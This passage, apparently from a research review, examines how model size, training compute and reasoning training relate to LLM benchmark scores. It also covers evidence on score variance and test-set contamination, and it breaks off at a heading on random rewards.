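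Several clusters fitted a pattern that Lin and Huang call constraint-guided reasoning. The larger model first worked out the conditions that any answer had to satisfy, including some the problem left unstated, then used them to rule out candidates and check intermediate steps. The smaller model relied more on trial and error. Some advantages were specific to a subject, such as programming, where the larger Qwen model lost track less often because it updated the value of every variable after each operation.

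The procedure makes this account less certain than the scores. The prompt to Gemini stated that the larger model was right and the smaller one wrong, and a successful solution is likely to look better organised than a failed one whatever the model's size. Running the same procedure on a right and a wrong transcript from the same small model would show whether the descriptions reflect size or only success. The instructions to GPT-5.2 also favoured a general theme, because they called for removing subject-specific details, for example by replacing "chemical valency" with "structural constraints".

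Lin and Huang also had Gemini identify the first error in each failed attempt by a smaller model and assign it to one of five stages, from reading the question to writing the final answer. Most first errors came when the model translated the problem into mathematics or logic, or when it carried out the steps. On a scale from 0 (every error at the same stage) to 1 (errors spread evenly), the averages by subject ranged from 0.05 to 0.27. They conclude that the failures are systematic rather than random.

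The measure does not fully support that conclusion. The five stages are broad, so a model could make a different arithmetic slip in every attempt and still score 0. The filter had also selected questions that the smaller model usually failed.

### Logic puzzles with a difficulty setting

Logic puzzles combine the two approaches, because a solver must find a line of reasoning and a program can still adjust the difficulty. *ZebraLogic* (2025) generated grid puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues which attributes go together. It tested the Llama models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and reported that accuracy fell sharply as the puzzles grew. Accuracy still fell with larger models and more computation, a pattern the researchers called the "curse of complexity".

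Under the exponential curve for addition, accuracy at any finite model size falls towards the floor once problems are long enough, and extra parameters only move the fall to longer problems. Accuracy can therefore still decline in larger models even if size brings a large benefit. That benefit is measured by how much longer problems can get before accuracy falls.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 21 types of grid puzzle, including Sudoku and Tents, a puzzle about placing tents next to trees. Each of the four difficulty levels had five puzzles of each type, so each score below is a percentage of 105 puzzles.

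| Model | Trivial | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.8 | 69.5 | 58.1 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 77.1 | 56.2 | 41.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.1 | 53.3 | 44.8 | 0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69.5 | 44.8 | 21.0 | 0 |

In their discussion, Berdoz and colleagues report that DeepSeek V3.2 solved 51.4% of normal puzzles, but their counts for each puzzle type add up to 47 out of 105, or 44.8%. By either figure, the model solved about half of the normal puzzles and none of the hard ones. Its lead over Qwen3 235B grew from 8 points on trivial puzzles to 24 on normal ones, then disappeared on hard ones. The two models differ in developer and training recipe as well as size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

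The named difficulty levels also don't always match how hard the puzzles are for the models. None of the four models solved any of the easy Sudokus, yet GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 solved all five normal ones, and GPT-5 solved four of the five hard ones. GPT-5 also failed every trivial Rect puzzle but solved every easy one. Average accuracy across the 21 puzzle types declines smoothly as the levels get harder, even though accuracy on many individual types does not.

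Berdoz and colleagues interpret the failures on hard puzzles as fundamental limits, because the models used more tokens on them and still failed. DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 36,800 tokens on hard puzzles and 7,700 on trivial ones. But on five of the 21 puzzle types, Kimi K2 used exactly 65,536 tokens in every hard attempt, which was evidently the limit. Some of those attempts may have failed only because they ran out of tokens, and larger token budgets raised scores in McFadyen and colleagues' tests. The zero scores therefore show only how these models performed under this limit.

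Two other sets of tests show a similar pattern. *PRIME* (2026) tested models on boards of sizes 4 to 12, and the gap between models widened at intermediate sizes and partly closed at 12. Size 8 was an exception, where a 30B Qwen model built for programming scored 97% and matched GPT-OSS-120B.

*Medmarks* (2026) compared models grouped by size on medical tests. Large models scored about 87% on two of the easier tasks, where the smallest group scored 57% to 70%. On the hardest test, MedXpertQA, large models scored about 29% and the smallest group about 15%. *Medmarks* concludes that size brings diminishing returns on extremely difficult medical reasoning. Part of the narrowing is a floor effect, since low scores leave less room for a gap in percentage points. The gap shrinks from 17–30 points to 14, but in log-odds it shrinks only from 1.0–1.6 to 0.8, and the large models still answered about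 twice as many of the hardest questions correctly.

The size groups mix models from different developers, and differences in training can matter more than a whole size class. Qwen3's 4B, 14B and 30B reasoning models each beat the average of the next larger size group, while IBM's Granite 4.0 and the Olmo 3 models did worse than models in smaller groups.

### Current families on the hardest tests

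Evaluators still have few measurements of how model size affects scores on the hardest current tests. One family with scores on both easy and very hard tests is Anthropic's Claude 4.5, which comes in three versions, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic does not publish their parameter counts, so this order, from smallest to largest, is presumed. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) reports the scores below, in percent. Humanity's Last Exam consists of very difficult questions from many academic fields.

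| Test | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus | Haiku-to-Opus gap (points) | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.3 | 97.7 | 97.9 | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| AIME | 57.8 | 52.2 | 94.4 | 36.6 | 2.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4.7 | 6.6 | 12.2 | 7.5 | 1.0 |

The gap in points between Haiku and Opus is almost the same on GSM8K, where scores are near the ceiling, as on Humanity's Last Exam, where they are near the floor. The gap is about five times as large on AIME. The middle model scored below the smallest on AIME, probably because each model answered the 90 problems only once. The researchers warn that single runs on AIME and Humanity's Last Exam are not reproducible.

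Alibaba's Qwen3.5 is a better family for studying size because its parameter counts are public. *Alibaba's latest flagship models are open-weights MoE performers*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, reports that the models range from under 1B to 397B total parameters and that one of the smaller ones beats an OpenAI open model ten times its size. Because those two models come from different developers, the comparison reflects the training recipe as well as size.

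The independent tester Artificial Analysis compared two middle sizes of the family in *Qwen3.5 35B A3B (Reasoning) vs. Qwen3.5 27B (Reasoning)*. On Humanity's Last Exam, the 27B model scored 24% and the 35B model scored 21%. The 27B model has fewer parameters in total but uses all of them for each token, while the 35B model uses only 3B. Both models scored 1% on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, which is too low to show any difference there may be between them.

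These scores do not cover the whole range of sizes. Qwen's model card for the 397B version uses HLE-Verified, a revised edition of Humanity's Last Exam, and scores on different editions are not comparable. The Artificial Analysis index combines nine evaluations but does not include FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Comparing the small and large members of an open family on FrontierMath would need a separate experiment.

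*DecoyCount* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares three sizes of Qwen3.5 on a different hard task, counting objects in photographs. Each image suggests a wrong answer, such as six bottles in a package with "24" printed on it, and the test includes only images that three strong models had all miscounted. With image processing and decoding held fixed, accuracy was 14.1% for the 4B model and 19.4% for the 27B model, a gain of about 5 points for nearly seven times the parameters.

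The researchers also asked each question with a hint that named the rule, for example to ignore numbers written in the image. With the hint, accuracy rose from 22.9% at 4B to 32.7% at 27B. Size therefore helped more when the model was given the rule than when it had to work it out. Without the hint, the 27B model also gave the suggested wrong answer more often than the 4B model (50.7% against 43.8%).

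This is hard to reconcile with the idea that larger models are better at spotting unstated constraints, although counting objects in pictures is very different from olympiad mathematics. Larger models may find the constraints that a mathematics problem implies but not reliably guess what a person means by a casual question about a photograph.

Test-time compute made a bigger difference than model size on this task. In a separate run with one Qwen3.8 model, accuracy rose from 12.7% with no chain of thought to 27.2% with an unlimited one. That is a gain of about 0.9 in log-odds, compared with 0.4 for going from 4B to 27B.

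Scores for the largest open models from different developers do not consistently rise with total size. In February 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B* (2026) reported scores on the company's general index of 50 for GLM-5 (744B total parameters), 47 for Kimi K2.5 (about a trillion) and 45 for the 397B Qwen model. The order matches their active parameters (40B, 32B and 17B), but three models from three developers are too few to separate the effect of active size from differences in training.

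A newer generation can also matter more than such differences in size. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B* puts the newer 27B model, at its highest reasoning effort, at 52 on the index and the older 35B model at 30. Some of that 22-point gap may come from the 27B model's larger number of active parameters. But the older generation's 27B model led the 35B one by only 4 points, on a different version of the index, so most of the gap probably comes from the newer recipe and the higher effort setting.

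## Statistical comparisons of many released models

Researchers can begin to separate the effects of size and training by running a regression on hundreds of released models, comparing models of different sizes from one developer and models of similar size from several. But these models were not trained for the comparison, so many of their differences go unmeasured.

### A regression over 809 models

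*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), an MIT study, covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most of the scores came from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The main test was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the academic knowledge test MMLU, with scores corrected for lucky guesses.

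They measured scale by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which they estimated as

$$C = 6 \times N \times D$$

*N* is the parameter count and *D* is the number of training tokens. For Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, this gives about 8 × 10²³ operations.

The team then fitted this equation to the scores, where *y* is the corrected score as a fraction:

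$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta \log_{10} C + \text{period} + \text{developer} + \text{residual}$$

The left side is the score in log-odds. The period term has one value for each of three spans of release dates and captures progress that the whole field shared. The developer term has one value for each of ten major companies and for three groups of other developers, sorted by size. The residual captures everything else, such as a particular model's fine-tuning.

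The estimate of *β* is 0.79 (standard error 0.19), so ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. This raises a score of 5% to about 10%, a score of 50% to about 69% and a score of 95% to about 98%.

The team used a Shapley decomposition to divide the differences in scores among these factors. Large companies tend to train large models, so compute's share of the variation depends on whether it enters the equation before or after the developer. The method averages over every possible order. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation, the developer 14% and shared progress about 7%. The remaining 47% is specific to individual models. Among the 122 models from the ten major companies, compute's share rises to 45% and the model-specific share falls to 36%.

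### Compute at the frontier, efficiency below it

Mertens and colleagues also express each advantage as a compute factor, the multiple of compute that would raise the score by the same amount. A developer term of *ν* gives a factor of

$$M = 10^{\nu/\beta}$$

Nvidia's term is 1.41, so at equal compute and in the same period, a typical Nvidia model would score 80% where one from a small developer scored 50%. The small developer would need about 61 times as much compute to catch up. This factor is 60.5 for Microsoft and 2.3 for DeepSeek, so the gap between the most and least efficient major companies is about 27-fold.

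Dividing by a shallow slope turns moderate score differences into large, uncertain compute factors. Nvidia's factor would be about 27 if the true slope were one standard error higher, and about 230 if it were one standard error lower.

A factor of 61 is still small compared with the growth in compute of the largest models. The best model's corrected score rose from 30.2% in the first period, for Llama 2 70B, to 84.6% in the last, for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute. Mertens and colleagues compared this rise with the change between the smallest models from major companies that could reach a score of 15%. Early in the period, the smallest was Google's Flan-UL2, and later it was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which used one-fiftieth of the compute. The table shows how much each source contributed to both changes, in log-odds.

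| Source of the change | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute alone accounts for more than the whole rise in scores, because GPT-4.5 did worse than the equation predicts for an OpenAI model with that much compute. Among the small models, shared progress and the developers' own methods made up for a fiftyfold cut in compute. The contrast is partly due to how the team chose the models, since the highest scorer in a period is usually one of the largest models, and the smallest model to reach a fixed score is necessarily an efficient one.

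The headline estimate that compute explains 80–90% of frontier performance is based on compute's share of each model's score, instead of its share of the change. That share is 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. These percentages depend on the unit used for compute, which is arbitrary, because changing the unit shifts the zero point of the logarithm. Both figures follow from the published coefficients if compute is measured in units of 10¹⁸ operations. Units of 10²¹ operations would give about 62% and 84%.

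The slope is also shallower for large models. Among the major companies' models with above-median compute, a tenfold increase in compute added 0.47 to the log-odds, compared with 1.10 for those below the median. At the lower slope, compute accounts for about 1.7, or two-thirds, of GPT-4.5's 2.5-point lead in log-odds over Llama 2 70B.

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's size, so its compute is an outside estimate. When the team dropped the 16 models with estimates from that source, DeepSeek V3 was the best remaining model, with a score of 73.2%. Compute then accounted for 1.5 of the rise in log-odds since Llama 2 70B. The team's table gives the total rise as 2.5, but the two scores imply 1.8. Compute is the largest contributor in each version, but the range "80–90%" greatly understates the uncertainty in its share.

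The fiftyfold saving at the lower end does not count the compute used to train a larger model. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by pruning a 15B model, removing most of its weights, and then retraining the remainder with the larger model as teacher. The listed compute covers only the retraining and corresponds to about 100 billion training tokens, far too few to pretrain a model of that quality from scratch. Mertens and colleagues include teacher models among the possible sources of a developer's advantage, so part of the "secret sauce" in small models is compute used to train a larger one.

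### Harder mathematics

The same analysis on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in the MATH collection, covered 785 models. Compute again accounted for most of the frontier scores, 75% for the early leader and 73% for the later one. But training differences mattered more than on MMLU-Pro. Shared progress was equivalent to an 11-fold increase in compute, compared with 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro.

The larger difference was between models from the same developer. On MMLU-Pro, after adjusting for developer and release period, the gap between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles of efficiency was equivalent to a 41-fold difference in compute. On MATH Level 5, the ratio was 186. The 41-fold ratio corresponds to a log-odds gap of about 1.3, similar to the gap between scores of 35% and 65%. At the same slope of log-odds against log compute, a 186-fold ratio would correspond to a gap of about 1.8, similar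 to that between 29% and 71%.

Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers trained specifically for mathematics. This fits the controlled experiments, in which mathematical text and worked solutions changed MATH scores far more than scores on general knowledge. The gap may also be wider because Mertens and colleagues used the base model's token count when a fine-tuned model's own count was unavailable. A general model and a version of it fine-tuned for mathematics would then have the same compute, and the whole difference between their scores would count as efficiency.

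The comparison also suggests that compute matters slightly more on the harder test. A simple curve fitted to the data, without adjusting for developer or date, is about 20% steeper on MATH Level 5 than on MMLU-Pro. This evidence is weak because the tests also differ in subject and format.

### What a single measure of compute leaves out

Compute combines size with the amount of training text, so the slope of 0.79 reflects both rather than size alone. A 1B model trained on 10 trillion tokens and a 10B model trained on 1 trillion use the same compute, so the equation predicts the same score for both, but the standard scaling law predicts a loss of 2.21 for the smaller model and 2.06 for the larger one.

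The effect of a tenfold increase in model size therefore depends on how much training data is used. If the number of tokens stays the same, compute rises tenfold and the predicted gain is 0.79. If the tokens also increase tenfold, compute rises a hundredfold and the predicted gain is 1.58.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) includes both quantities as separate variables in a regression across 41 open-weight models from five families. The test measures whether a model can track what a character in a story believes. One character puts a book in a box, another moves it to a basket, and the model must complete a sentence about where the first character will look. If that character was absent during the move, the answer is the box.

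Of the three predictors, only parameter count had a clear effect. Each tenfold increase in size added about 8 points to accuracy, while the number of training tokens and instruction tuning (fine-tuning to follow requests) made no significant difference. Together, the three explained 44% of the variation. Models within a family often train on similar amounts of text, so token counts differ mainly between families, where they may also reflect other differences in training. The lack of a clear token effect is therefore less informative than the size effect. The best model, an OLMo 2 with 13B parameters, beat a 32B model from the same family.

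Neither regression covers much reasoning training. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models because their data did not include the compute these models use while answering. With those models included, frontier progress appeared to depend less on training compute. Their data also end in March 2025, before developers released most of the current reasoning models. The slope describes models that mostly answered without long chains of thought, so using it to predict how much a larger model gains on AIME after reinforcement learning would be a mistake.

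Some of the effect may also be due to training quality rather than compute, because developers may prepare data and fine-tune more carefully for their largest models. The developer term removes only advantages that apply to all of a company's models, so the estimated effect of compute would include some of the benefit of this extra care.

### Two panels of nine models that disagree

Two smaller studies from late 2026, both of which include reasoning models, report very different correlations between parameter count and accuracy. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, tested nine open-weight models on variations of grade-school mathematics problems in up to eleven languages and found a correlation of 0.025, or practically zero. Sugiura, Makino and Ishida (2026), in *JFinBench*, tested nine open-weight models on Japanese financial examinations and found a correlation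 of 0.82.

Beesetty's counts of failures give these accuracies:

| Model | Parameters | Trained for reasoning | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14B | Yes | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32B | Yes | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32B | No | 36.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14B | Yes | 34.3 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 12B | No | 10.7 |
| Yi | 34B | No | 6.9 |
| Phi-3.5 | 3.8B | No | 4.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 47B total | No | 2.0 |
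| Neural-Chat | 7B | No | 0.5 |

The three models trained for reasoning averaged 43.0% and the other six 10.1%. Two of the reasoning models have only 14B parameters, and two of the three largest models without reasoning training were among the weaker performers. Reasoning training therefore hides any effect of size in this group. Other differences in training also matter, because Qwen2.5 and Yi are nearly the same size and neither had reasoning training, yet their scores differ by 30 points.

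The near-zero correlation also depends heavily on Mixtral, which has the most total parameters of any model in the table but uses only about 13B for each token. Counting it as a 13B model would raise the correlation from 0.025 to about 0.38. Beesetty warns against treating these models as a scale of ability, since reasoning training, size and probably numerical precision all vary together. The problems come from only eight templates.

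### Kimi K3 and the financial examinations

Sugiura and colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI built their test from six professional examinations in accounting, tax, financial planning and banking, held between May and August 2026. The models answered 321 questions without tools. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 95.8%, but Anthropic does not publish its size, so the correlation covers only open-weight models.

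The two largest are from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion total parameters. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* reports that it activates 16 of its 896 experts at a time. Moonshot built it while short of computing power. The company's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum that it lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to concentrate on research and efficiency (Fortune, 2026).

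Kimi K3 scored 79.9% on the financial questions. Moonshot then trained the same model further after pretraining to produce Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 83.4%. K3.1 Pro has the same number of parameters as K3 and wrote fewer tokens per question (about 14,300, compared with 16,600), so neither model size nor longer answers explain the gain of 3.5 points, or 0.23 in log-odds. Each score is the average of three runs, and K3's runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

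The two Kimi models are the largest and highest-scoring open-weight models in the group. They share one pretrained model, so a good part of the 0.82 correlation depends on a single pretraining run. Below them, the ranking depends less on size. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 73.1%, 11 to 15 points higher than three models roughly twice its size, which have about a trillion parameters each.

### Why the correlations differ

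Chance could explain much of the disagreement. By a standard approximation for nine independent models, a measured correlation of 0.025 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.65 to 0.68, and a measured correlation of 0.82 is compatible with one from about 0.34 to 0.96. Both studies are therefore consistent with a true correlation of about 0.5.

The tests also differ in content. When Sugiura and colleagues classified the failures on their examinations, the most common cause was a missing or wrong fact, such as the detailed requirements of a statute, while calculation errors were rare. Larger models tend to store more facts, and *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that size explains 79% of the variation in factual recall across 16 dense models. A strong correlation between size and accuracy on these examinations is therefore expected. Grade-school word problems need little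 specialist knowledge, and accuracy on them depends more on whether a model has learned to work through the steps.

Sugiura and colleagues' second experiment supports this explanation. They gave the models a terminal and web access to look up laws. Kimi K3 rose from 79.9% to 91.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 73.1% to 91.5%. Flash has roughly a fifth of K3's parameters, but it caught up once it could find the facts it lacked. The overall ranking still changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.87 between the two settings. The team suggests that knowledge stored in a model may help it decide what to look up, although general ability would produce the same pattern.

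Reasoning training varies less among the financial examination's models, all of which the team ran at their highest reasoning setting or with thinking mode on. In Beesetty's group, a third of the models had reasoning training, and its effect was much larger than any plausible effect of going from 14B to 34B.

The correlation between model size and accuracy depends on the range of sizes compared, even when the effect of size is constant. Suppose that each tenfold increase in parameters adds 1 to the log-odds of a correct answer, and that differences in training add variation with a standard deviation of 1. If most of the models lie within a factor of ten of the middle size, the correlation between log size and log-odds is about 0.71. If most lie within a factor of two, it is about 0.29, because size varies less and differences in training account for more of the variation in scores.

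A correlation between size and accuracy can depend heavily on the models with the most extreme sizes. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, reports a correlation of 0.56 between size and average score over 17 models. Three of these are proprietary models whose sizes the researchers estimated. Among the 14 models with published sizes, no correlation between size and answer quality was statistically significant. The overall correlation may therefore come from the three companies' better training, from real differences in size, or partly from errors in the size estimates.

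*EuraGovExam* (Kim, Gil and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 open models from 2B to 72B on civil-service examinations from Asia and Europe, with each question presented as an image. Accuracy rose by about 17 points for every tenfold increase in size, but even across this wide range, size explained only 41% of the variation. Three 7B models scored 32.3%, 12.4% and 7.2%, and a 2B Qwen model scored 25.5%, higher than a 13B LLaVA model at 19.0%. Part of the difference reflects how well each model reads documents and unfamiliar scripts, which has little to do with its reasoning.

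Size can also matter more than training quality when the task is narrow and the models are small. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) tests how many pairings a model can keep track of within a prompt. Across 11 models of up to 3B parameters, it finds that capacity rises with size, while the difference between older and modern training recipes has no clear effect after adjusting for size. Only three of the models had modern recipes, so the comparison could easily have missed a real benefit from training.

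### Total and active parameters on one index

These comparisons also depend on whether they count total or active parameters, as with Mixtral. In a December 2026 article on the new MiniCPM5 model, Artificial Analysis compared small open models by both counts. The scores are from its general index, which it has revised since comparing the largest open models in February, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

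| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | 15B | 2.77B | 11 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 30B | 30B | 6 |
| K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B | 36B | about 4B | 14 |

MiniCPM5, a reasoning model from the Chinese laboratory OpenBMB, scored 5 points more than Meta's Muse Glimmer with half the total parameters and 91% fewer active parameters. K2 Horizon scored 3 points more than MiniCPM5 with 2.4 times the total parameters and 1.4 times the active ones. No open model in the comparison with fewer total or active parameters matches MiniCPM5's score.

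Muse Glimmer has the most active parameters of the three models and the second most total parameters, but it scores lowest. Neither count can explain its position, so differences in training or architecture must outweigh its advantage in size. The other two models rank in order of size by both counts, but a single pair cannot show which count predicts the score better.

MiniCPM5 also did better on the company's knowledge test, which rewards correct answers and penalises invented ones. It scored −2, while Qwen3.8 27B scored −6 and K2 Horizon −11. A model can raise its score by declining to answer when unsure, and developers can train that habit without adding parameters, so these scores do not show that the smallest model stores the most facts.

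## Studies of how reliable the benchmark scores are

A small model can match a much larger one's test score without reasoning as well. It may have had a lucky run, its training data may have contained the test problems, or its base model may respond to training in a way that others do not. Researchers have measured all three effects, mostly on competition mathematics, which provides much of the evidence for small reasoning models.

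### Chance on a 30-question test

Each AIME question is worth 3.3 points, and a model that samples its answers randomly gets different questions right on each run. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models of 1.5B or 7B parameters 20 times each. On AIME 2024, scores for the same model varied by up to 15 points. They describe this as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but the standard deviations they list for ten runs of each model never exceed 9, so the 15 points are better read as the gap between a model's best and worst runs.

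A score has one error because the model could have answered the same questions differently, and another because the contest could have asked different questions. Suppose a model solves an average share *p* of *n* questions over *K* runs, and its chance of success varies between questions with variance *s*². If the questions are a random sample of similar ones, the variance of its average score is

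$$\frac{p(1-p) - s^2}{nK} + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

More runs shrink the first term but not the second. If all 30 questions were equally hard for a model that scores 50%, the standard error would be 9.1 points for one run and 1.1 points for an average over 64. In practice, a model solves some questions nearly every time and others almost never, which moves much of the error into the second term. Hochlehnert and colleagues' results for two of the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models give these rough estimates for AIME 2024, in points:

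| Model | Average score | Error of one run | Error of a 64-run average | Error from having 30 questions | Total error with 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28.7 | 4.8 | 0.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 7B | 52.3 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

Averaging 64 runs gives a precise measure of how a model does on one particular AIME, but a much less precise estimate of how it would do on similar problems. Reducing the error from the choice of questions to 2 points would take about 340 questions, or more than eleven years of AIME.

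The choice of questions matters less when two models are compared on the same test, because many questions are hard for both, but it can still reverse a ranking. For example, MobileLLM-R1's lead over Qwen3-0.6B on AIME 2024 was nearly four times the standard error from random variation in their answers over 64 runs, yet it disappeared on AIME 2025.

Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, report error margins that fall between these two kinds of uncertainty. They run each model four times per question and count every answer as an independent trial, with variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*N* for *N* answers. GPT-5 scores 91.3%, plus or minus 2.4 points, on 130 problems from four contests. This margin is wider than needed for those 130 problems but too narrow for new contests, by up to a factor of two if the model always solves some questions and never solves the rest.

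Evaluation settings add more variation. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that scores on AIME 2024 changed by up to 8 points when they ran the same model on different computer clusters. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points across their three tests. When they retested published models under one setup, several reported gains largely disappeared. The developers of three Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points over the 1.5B DeepSeek model. In the retest, the three models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, against 28.7% for the DeepSeek model. DeepScaleR, built on the same base, kept a clear lead at 37.0%.

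Developers can also benefit from chance by testing several versions of a model during training and reporting the best result. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) gives the example of a 1.7B model that scored 43.9% on AIME 2025 at its best point in training and 41.1% at the end.

### Test problems in the training data

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked for contamination by showing models only the beginning of a test problem. If a model continues the text word for word, it has probably seen the problem before. The table shows the percentage of problems that each of two similarly sized models completed exactly. The LiveMathBench version is from May 2025, after both models were released.

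| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, shown 80% | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, shown 60% | Llama 3.1 8B, shown 80% | Llama 3.1 8B, shown 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.8 | 54.6 | 17.8 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 56.7 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |

Llama's results show that a model can sometimes guess the last fifth of a problem, so the 60% columns are the better test. They measure memory of the problem statement, not of the solution. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of MATH-500 problems after seeing only 60% of the text, compared with 72.2% after seeing all of it. On AIME 2024, it correctly answered four of the 30 problems with the full text and four with only the first 40%. Over 16 runs with the full text, it averaged 18.3% on AIME 2024 and 6.9% on AIME 2025.

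Larger models in the same family memorize more benchmark problems. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen3 base models 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and the 4B, 8B and 14B models completed the rest exactly for 21.8%, 32.0% and 43.6% of the problems. None completed any AIME 2025 problem, so the trend is unlikely to reflect better guessing. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports a similar trend in answers to partial problems, from Qwen3-0.6B up to a mixture-of-experts model with 30B total parameters. Old tests can therefore exaggerate the benefit of size within a family.

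Balunovic and colleagues used human contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty between years. If a model's 2025 score matches a certain percentile of human contestants, its 2024 score should match roughly the same percentile. On the 2024 AIME, many models scored 10 to 20 points higher than expected, and QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba reasoning model, scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, which is less well known and less likely to appear in training data.

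Contamination can also reverse the ranking of two models of the same size. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested two 7B models: LIMR, which was trained with reinforcement learning, and s1.1, which was trained on worked solutions. LIMR scored higher on AIME 2024 (30.7% to 19.0%), but s1.1 scored higher on AIME 2025 (21.0% to 7.8%).

### How the effect grows with repetition and model size

These audits cannot show how much contamination it takes to raise a model's score, because outsiders do not know what the model's training data contained. To control the amount, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, pretrained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. They then had the models write out solutions.

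Scores rose with model size and with the number of copies of the test problems in the training text. Accuracy stayed near that of the uncontaminated models with ten copies or fewer, then jumped at around 100. At any number of copies, loss on the test problems fell by a larger proportion in larger models, even though the copies made up a smaller share of their training text. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so 100 copies made up about 20% of the text for the 34M model and 2% for the 344M model.

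The models had memorised the problems without learning to solve them. Their accuracy fell to between 0% and 0.04% when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. With heavy contamination, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by a factor of up to 40. The drop was larger for long solutions than for short ones, because one wrong token can stop a model from reproducing the rest of a memorised solution. A reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens at a high temperature is therefore unlikely to recite a whole solution, although it could still remember the final answer.

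Additional fresh text weakened the effect, and did so sooner in the larger models tested. With enough fresh text, further training could raise a 93M model's loss on the test problems at just one copy. For a 34M model, this took 32 copies. Released small models are trained on far more fresh text. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, was trained on about 60,000 tokens per parameter, 3,000 times the ratio in the main experiment. The finding that larger models gain more from contamination therefore may not hold for released models, although the tests on Qwen3 showed the same trend.

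### Training on variants of test problems

Developers usually remove exact copies of test problems from their data, but problems with the same solution and different wording are harder to find. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining text and all of its fine-tuning data for such variants. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces programming test and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Published filtering methods each removed at most 6.5% of these variants. They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, a problem the Olmo team has since corrected.

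Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned models on variants of half of a test's problems and tested them on the other half. Accuracy on problems with no variant in the training data rose by up to 22 points. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, it rose by 10 to 11 points even when variants made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, the rate they estimated for Olmo 3's data. Scores on related tests mostly did not improve, and training on texts that were only similar in topic did not help. The researchers conclude that the models learned the style and structure of a particular test rather than a broad skill.

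The evidence for inflated scores is strong, but the evidence against broader learning is weaker. The related test for MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored 28%, against 24% for guessing, and the related test for ZebraLogic, which contains logic puzzles, consisted of science questions. The team also found no MuSR variants in Olmo 3's data, so the gain of 10 to 11 points shows how much variants at such a rate could raise a MuSR score, not how much they raised Olmo 3's. For MBPP, the definition of a variant is broad enough to include ordinary programming lessons. For example, one MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, and a model that learns to do this from another example has learned something useful.

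### Random rewards that raise scores

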